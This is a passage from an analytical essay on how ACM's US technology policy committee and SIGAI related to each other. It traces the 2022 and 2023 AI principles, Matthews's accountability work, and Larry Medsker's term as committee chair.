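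Legitimacy and competency is the first principle because it applies before anyone builds anything. The 2017 principles were mostly about how the bank should run its loan program, while this one is about whether the program should exist at all. The program's designers need explicit authorization and knowledge of lending, and the people it affects should widely regard it as legitimate. A program that refused loans because of sock colour could be statistically sound and still fail that last requirement. Under the principle, projects with no scientific basis should not go ahead, and its example is inferring personality from faces. Medsker's 2021 column had attacked similar research, but so had others, and the TechBrief also called such claims suspect, so the resemblance is weak evidence that SIGAI had any influence.

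The environmental principle calls for estimates of emissions from both training and running a system, and for keeping those emissions reasonable given the accuracy the task needs. For example, a bank could not justify using a far larger model to make its predictions slightly better.

Under the new statement, how open the bank should be depends on what is at stake. Baeza-Yates and Matthews recommend sorting systems into "impact tiers", with stricter transparency requirements in the higher tiers, and name credit, hiring and housing among the high-impact areas. The tiers narrow the gap that the 2017 statement left between a private bank and a public housing agency, although the new statement does not specify the number of tiers or what each requires.

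The section on trade-offs also addresses a weakness of the 2017 statement, its exception for trade secrets. A company may still allow access only to qualified people, but it may not use secrecy to justify "limiting third-party scrutiny". Other trade-offs depend on the application. A missed diagnosis can be much worse than a false alarm, while in criminal justice a false positive may put an innocent person in prison, so the most accurate setting overall is rarely the best. The professionals who apply the principles must make these choices after consulting the people affected. This is sensible, but it leaves the refused applicant without a fixed standard to hold the bank to, which was much of Deborah Johnson's complaint about the earlier principles.

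### What Matthews had learned

Jeanna Matthews's article on AI accountability, written between the two statements, helps explain several of the changes. It describes the resistance to inspection in Idaho and New York, as well as ten "antipatterns", or harmful habits, in systems already in use. One is reusing software in a setting its designers never expected. Police forces, for example, adapted a method for predicting earthquakes to predict crime. Predictions do not affect earthquakes, but sending police to a district affects how many arrests they make there. The 2022 accountability principle accordingly makes organisations responsible for the entire system in its specific context, not only for its parts.

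Matthews also criticized vendors for contract terms that stop customers from publishing test results. The 2022 statement asks developers to remove such terms and help outsiders test their systems. Another antipattern is transparency that leaves nobody accountable, and the statement requires any disclosure to come with a way for people to seek redress. Matthews doubted that market forces would fix errors when the buyer of a system and the people it is used to judge have different interests. The 2022 statement expresses the same doubt and calls on policymakers to mandate audit trails.

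Matthews had written that there are often trade-offs between accuracy and explainability, but the 2022 statement says that in many cases there is no trade-off. Matthews also proposed that people be able to inspect and correct the data a system holds about them, citing the roughly 130,000 jobs that legal workers lost between 2006 and 2016 through errors in E-Verify, an American system for checking the right to work. The 2022 principles do not include this proposal. They let people question an outcome but give them no specific right to see their own data.

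### Who wrote them

Unlike the 2017 statement, the 2022 one names its contributors, in a footnote. The lead authors were Matthews and the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates. Eight people made "important contributions", among them Simson Garfinkel, whom SIGAI had listed as a member in 2017, and Stuart Shapiro, USACM's chair that year. Another 15, including Hendler, gave comments or other help. The footnote does not list Medsker, nor does it list Sven Koenig and Nicholas Mattei, who had joined the group with IEEE in 2017, or Sanmay Das, whom ACM's rosters from 2021 and about 2023 list as SIGAI's chair.

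The footnote is good evidence of who did the main work, so SIGAI's leaders probably did not have a large, unacknowledged role, though they could have had a small one. Committee members who read a draft without commenting, or only voted on it, might not be listed, and Medsker, who became USTPC's chair the following year, could have been one of them. The footnote also gives no affiliations, so it does not show which contributors belonged to SIGAI in 2022 or whether any group had asked them to take part. The special interest groups as a whole may have had input through comments from their two representatives on the Technology Policy Council, Matthews and Michel Beaudouin-Lafon.

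ACM's announcement of the 2020 statement on facial recognition names only Hendler and otherwise credits the expertise of the committee's members, who include computer scientists, lawyers and policy professionals. Medsker could have helped draft the statement as a committee member, but neither the announcement nor SIGAI's 11 July post says so.

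## What changed when SIGAI's policy officer led the US committee?

Larry Medsker became chair of USTPC in 2023, six years after joining the committee, and remained SIGAI's public policy officer. If ACM's 2025 procedures are a guide, ACM's president rather than SIGAI made the appointment. Medsker's work for SIGAI may have helped Medsker get the job, but the chair's role was to lead the committee, not to represent SIGAI.

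### The promise to SIGAI's members

In a blog post in August 2023, Medsker told SIGAI's members about the new position and promised to report regularly on USTPC's resources and current issues. Medsker added that USTPC wanted SIGAI's experts to help identify emerging issues, write policy statements and present at hearings. In a September newsletter column, Medsker repeated the promise and asked the experts to help draft documents, brief policymakers and take part in webinars. The September requests were probably more realistic, since few volunteers get to testify at a hearing.

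The invitation to help write the next documents was a step forward, because in 2017 USACM had asked SIGAI for help only after the principles were final. SIGAI's members gained no new rights and would still have had to follow the committee's ordinary procedures. But AI researchers who had never heard of USTPC now knew they could write to the person who led it.

Medsker also assured members that USTPC was "entirely apolitical" and existed to help policymakers and the public understand computing. The committee doesn't take sides between parties, but in its 2020 statement on facial recognition it called on governments and companies to suspend uses of the technology. Medsker included the statement in a list of sample documents but gave only its title, so members again did not learn from SIGAI that USTPC had called for a suspension.

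### The principles on generative AI

Medsker's list also included new principles on generative AI, which ACM's Technology Policy Council and its US and European committees had issued jointly on 27 June 2023. The work was probably done under the previous chair, Jeremy Epstein, since the US committee's reporting year starts on 1 July and Medsker was still the "new" chair in August.

ACM SIGAI's *GenAI* (2023), a blog post from September, presented the principles to members. It repeats the committees' warning that generative AI could cause "significant or even catastrophic harm" and that existing ways of preventing such harm would probably not be enough. Its explanation of where the principles came from is confusing. After naming the subjects of four new principles, the post continues, "The four principles were derived and adapted from" the 2022 statement, so a reader could easily conclude that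 the new principles and the adapted ones were the same. The committees added four new principles, adapted four others from the 2022 statement, and kept five more from it unchanged.

| Origin | Subjects |
|---|---|
| New in 2023 | Limits of use; ownership; personal data control; correctability |
| Adapted from 2022 | Transparency; auditability and contestability; limiting environmental impacts; security and privacy |
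| Unchanged from 2022 | Legitimacy and competency; minimizing harm; interpretability and explainability; maintainability; accountability and responsibility |

The post does not list the five unchanged principles, but they must be the ones in the last row, because the 2022 statement had nine principles and the committees adapted four. That makes thirteen in total, or eight without the unchanged ones.

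Suppose the bank has a chatbot write the letter refusing the woman's loan, and the letter cites a missed payment that never happened. The committees needed new principles for cases like this. Limits of use concern whether the bank should use a chatbot for this at all. Correctability concerns how the mistake gets fixed, and personal data control concerns what happens to her records, such as whether a company may train its next model on them. Ownership probably matters less to her than to the writers whose work the chatbot was trained on.

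Personal data control brings back part of a subject that Jeanna Matthews had raised and the 2022 principles had left out. The subject had also become more pressing because generative models are trained on enormous datasets, which can include material about people who have never dealt with the company developing the model.

Matthews also co-wrote the 2023 principles, according to BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023). Matthews told the outlet that it was one thing to have ChatGPT write a poem, or polish a text whose content the user knows well and can check, but Matthews and the other authors wanted regulation for certain high-risk uses. A loan officer who signs the chatbot's letter without checking it against the woman's file is clearly not using it in a way Matthews considered safe. SIGAI did not name the authors in its post or claim any part in the work.

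The post also summarizes a TechBrief on generative AI by David Leslie and Francesca Rossi. They called for a rapid, internationally coordinated response, with rules for the whole supply chain and controls in proportion to each product's risk. The TechBrief on facial recognition also made recommendations.

### A statement members heard about in advance

The post describes a document that USTPC had not yet issued about detection systems, which are programs that estimate whether a person or an AI produced a text, image or recording. Universities want to use them to check applications and assignments, and government agencies want to use them to tell whether letters from the public are real or generated. According to the post, no available system is reliable enough to be the only basis for a decision that could change someone's life or career. A university could treat a detector's result as a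 reason to talk to a student about an essay, but not as proof of cheating.

USTPC issued its statement on 6 October 2023. SIGAI's members had already been able to read the main argument while the document was "under development", whereas in 2017 and 2020 SIGAI's blog covered the committee's statements only after publication. This is the best evidence that Medsker's two roles improved the connection between SIGAI and the committee. But the blog post gave the address of ACM's policy office for "additional resources" without asking for comments on the draft, and there is no sign that anyone contributed to the statement on SIGAI's behalf.

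### The committee's first year under Medsker

ACM (2024) published USTPC's annual report for July 2023 to June 2024, which Medsker submitted as chair. The committee had grown to about 200 members. It had issued eleven documents, and seven of them dealt with AI:

| Date | Subject | Addressed to |
|---|---|---|
| 7 July 2023 | National priorities for AI | White House science office |
| 7 August 2023 | AI in developing drugs and biological products | Food and Drug Administration |
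| 6 October 2023 | Systems that detect AI-generated content | General statement |
| 15 October 2023 | AI in political campaigns | Federal Election Commission |
| 24 October 2023 | The G7's Hiroshima principles on AI | Departments of State and Commerce |
| 29 November 2023 | AI and copyright | Copyright Office |
| 5 December 2023 | Federal agencies' own use of AI | Office of Management and Budget |

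All seven date from the first half of the year. The other four were about accessibility, privacy assessments and secure software. Most of the committee's documents answer government requests, so its output depends on what agencies ask and need not mean that it lost interest in AI in 2024. It also held webinars on AI regulation in October 2023 and on autonomous weapons in April 2024.

Matthews chaired the subcommittee on AI and algorithmic accountability, which was responsible for following developments in AI and spotting their policy implications early. Matthews also belonged to the seven-member "executive secretariat" that led the committee. ACM's *Subcommittees and Chairs* says that USTPC's chair appoints the subcommittees' leaders, so Medsker could probably have chosen someone from SIGAI for this one, but Matthews stayed. This was a sensible choice, given Matthews's experience with all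 three sets of principles, but it meant that the main work on AI policy took place outside SIGAI even when SIGAI's own officer led the committee.

The annual report does not mention SIGAI. Its plans for the following year name the European committee, two AI research institutes that were hosting a policy summit, and a United Nations conference on financing development. They refer to the rest of ACM only as "other structures and groups within ACM" that the committee intends to work with. An older ACM description of the committee was slightly more specific and listed special interest groups among its collaborators.

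This omission most likely means that there was no organized cooperation to report. A joint project, or a document drafted by SIGAI's experts, would have been an obvious thing to include, especially for a chair who had publicly asked for one. Medsker could easily have forgotten to mention some informal help from SIGAI's members, because the report is a rough document. It still contains a question to "Larry" about which TechBrief authors belonged to USTPC, and a sentence that introduces op-eds and interviews gives no examples.

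### What became of the regular reports

Medsker seems to have kept the promise of regular reports only briefly. In mid-2026, the newest entries on the front page of ACM SIGAI's blog were still Medsker's two posts from August and September 2023. Before those, the blog had been quiet for two years, since a notice for a webinar in June 2021.

Some reports may have appeared elsewhere, since *AI Matters* has also listed another blog address and the newsletter continued for a time before it stopped too. In October 2025, AI Matters' *Letter from Chairs* (2025) announced the newsletter's return "after a short pause", with a broader scope and a new format for researchers, practitioners and students. If the newsletter was not appearing, the missing reports can hardly be entirely Medsker's fault.

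SIGAI's annual report for 2024–25, which covers Medsker's second year as USTPC chair, has no section on public policy and does not mention USTPC, although it calls for closer integration with ACM as a whole. The newsletter's pause does not explain this omission. In 2019, SIGAI had counted Medsker's committee work as its own participation in USTPC. The omission is surprising if SIGAI's policy officer was running the committee that year, but Medsker may have given up the SIGAI post by then. The last clear record of Medsker in that post is the biography in the September 2023 column. If so, Medsker held both posts for less than the full two years as chair.

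### After Medsker's term

Medsker's term as chair ended in 2025. ACM then lists Medsker on USTPC's executive committee, presumably as immediate past chair. It is unclear who succeeded Medsker as chair, or whether SIGAI still has a public policy officer. Tulane University's *Tulane’s Nicholas Mattei Elected Chair of ACM SIGAI* lists SIGAI's elected officers for 2025 to 2028 as Mattei, Louise Dennis and Alan Tsang. Mattei was one of the SIGAI members in the 2017 joint group with IEEE, so SIGAI's chair, at least, has some experience of working with ACM's policy side. Jonathan Smith took over the AI subcommittee from Matthews, after the two had led it together some years earlier.

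ACM's policy bodies continued to work on AI. In its summer 2025 members' newsletter, ACM (2025) publicized the European committee's recommendations on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, on climate disclosure under the EU's AI Act, and on greener data centres. The last two address environmental impacts, a concern that ACM's committees had added to their principles in 2022.

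The fullest account of the American committee from SIGAI's side is again by Medsker, written with *AI Matters* and Ella Scallan, an editor at AIhub. AIhub's *Top AI ethics and policy issues of 2025* (4 March 2026) reports that USTPC called in 2025 for clear documentation, rigorous evaluation and effective oversight of AI. For AI agents, which act on their own instead of just making predictions, the committee asked for clear responsibility and strong monitoring. It also warned that chatbots could manipulate children, and recommended more national investment in education and training for workers.

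The feature adds that USTPC reaffirmed its call for a pause on facial recognition in high-risk settings where harm to civil rights is foreseeable. If so, the committee did not think in 2025 that its conditions for ending the pause had been met. The newsletter's writers also told SIGAI's members about the call, almost six years after the blog had left it out.

All these claims about USTPC rest on a single reference, a general list of the committee's policy products for 2025, so readers cannot tell which document contains which recommendation. The feature credits the committee's guidance on explainability with influencing policy discussions in healthcare, finance and critical infrastructure, but gives no example. Medsker had chaired the committee for part of that year and then sat on its executive committee, so this is an insider's assessment and needs better support. The feature looks ahead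 to the rest of 2026 but announces no new ACM statement.

The feature is still good evidence that SIGAI's newsletter continued to publicize USTPC after Medsker's term. The coverage seems to have followed the committee Medsker belonged to. The feature discusses the EU's AI Act at some length but never mentions ACM's European committee, which had published recommendations on that law.

### Direct access or dependence on one volunteer

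Medsker's two posts were arguably the closest connection SIGAI ever had with USTPC. As chair, Medsker knew which consultations were coming up, had a vote on the committee's positions and could tell SIGAI's members about a document before it was finished. The early description of the detection statement shows that this was useful. An ordinary committee member could have passed on the same news but would have had less authority to invite people to help.

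Another view is that the connection depended on one volunteer's spare time, and the evidence mostly supports it. Two posts and a column appeared within about two months of Medsker's becoming chair, and then the blog went quiet. Neither organisation's annual report describes any joint work. When SIGAI's writers returned to the subject in 2026, Medsker was among them again. Medsker also taught and edited a journal while chairing a committee of about 200 members, and nobody else at SIGAI seems to have been responsible for maintaining the connection.

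The two views are compatible, since access through one person can be real even if it is temporary. Medsker was unusually well placed to make that access permanent. The committee's current operating procedures date from January 2025, during Medsker's term, and could have included a seat for SIGAI. Medsker may have thought it improper to favour SIGAI over the other groups, or may never have considered the idea. Without such a seat, Medsker's successor had no duty to continue the arrangement.
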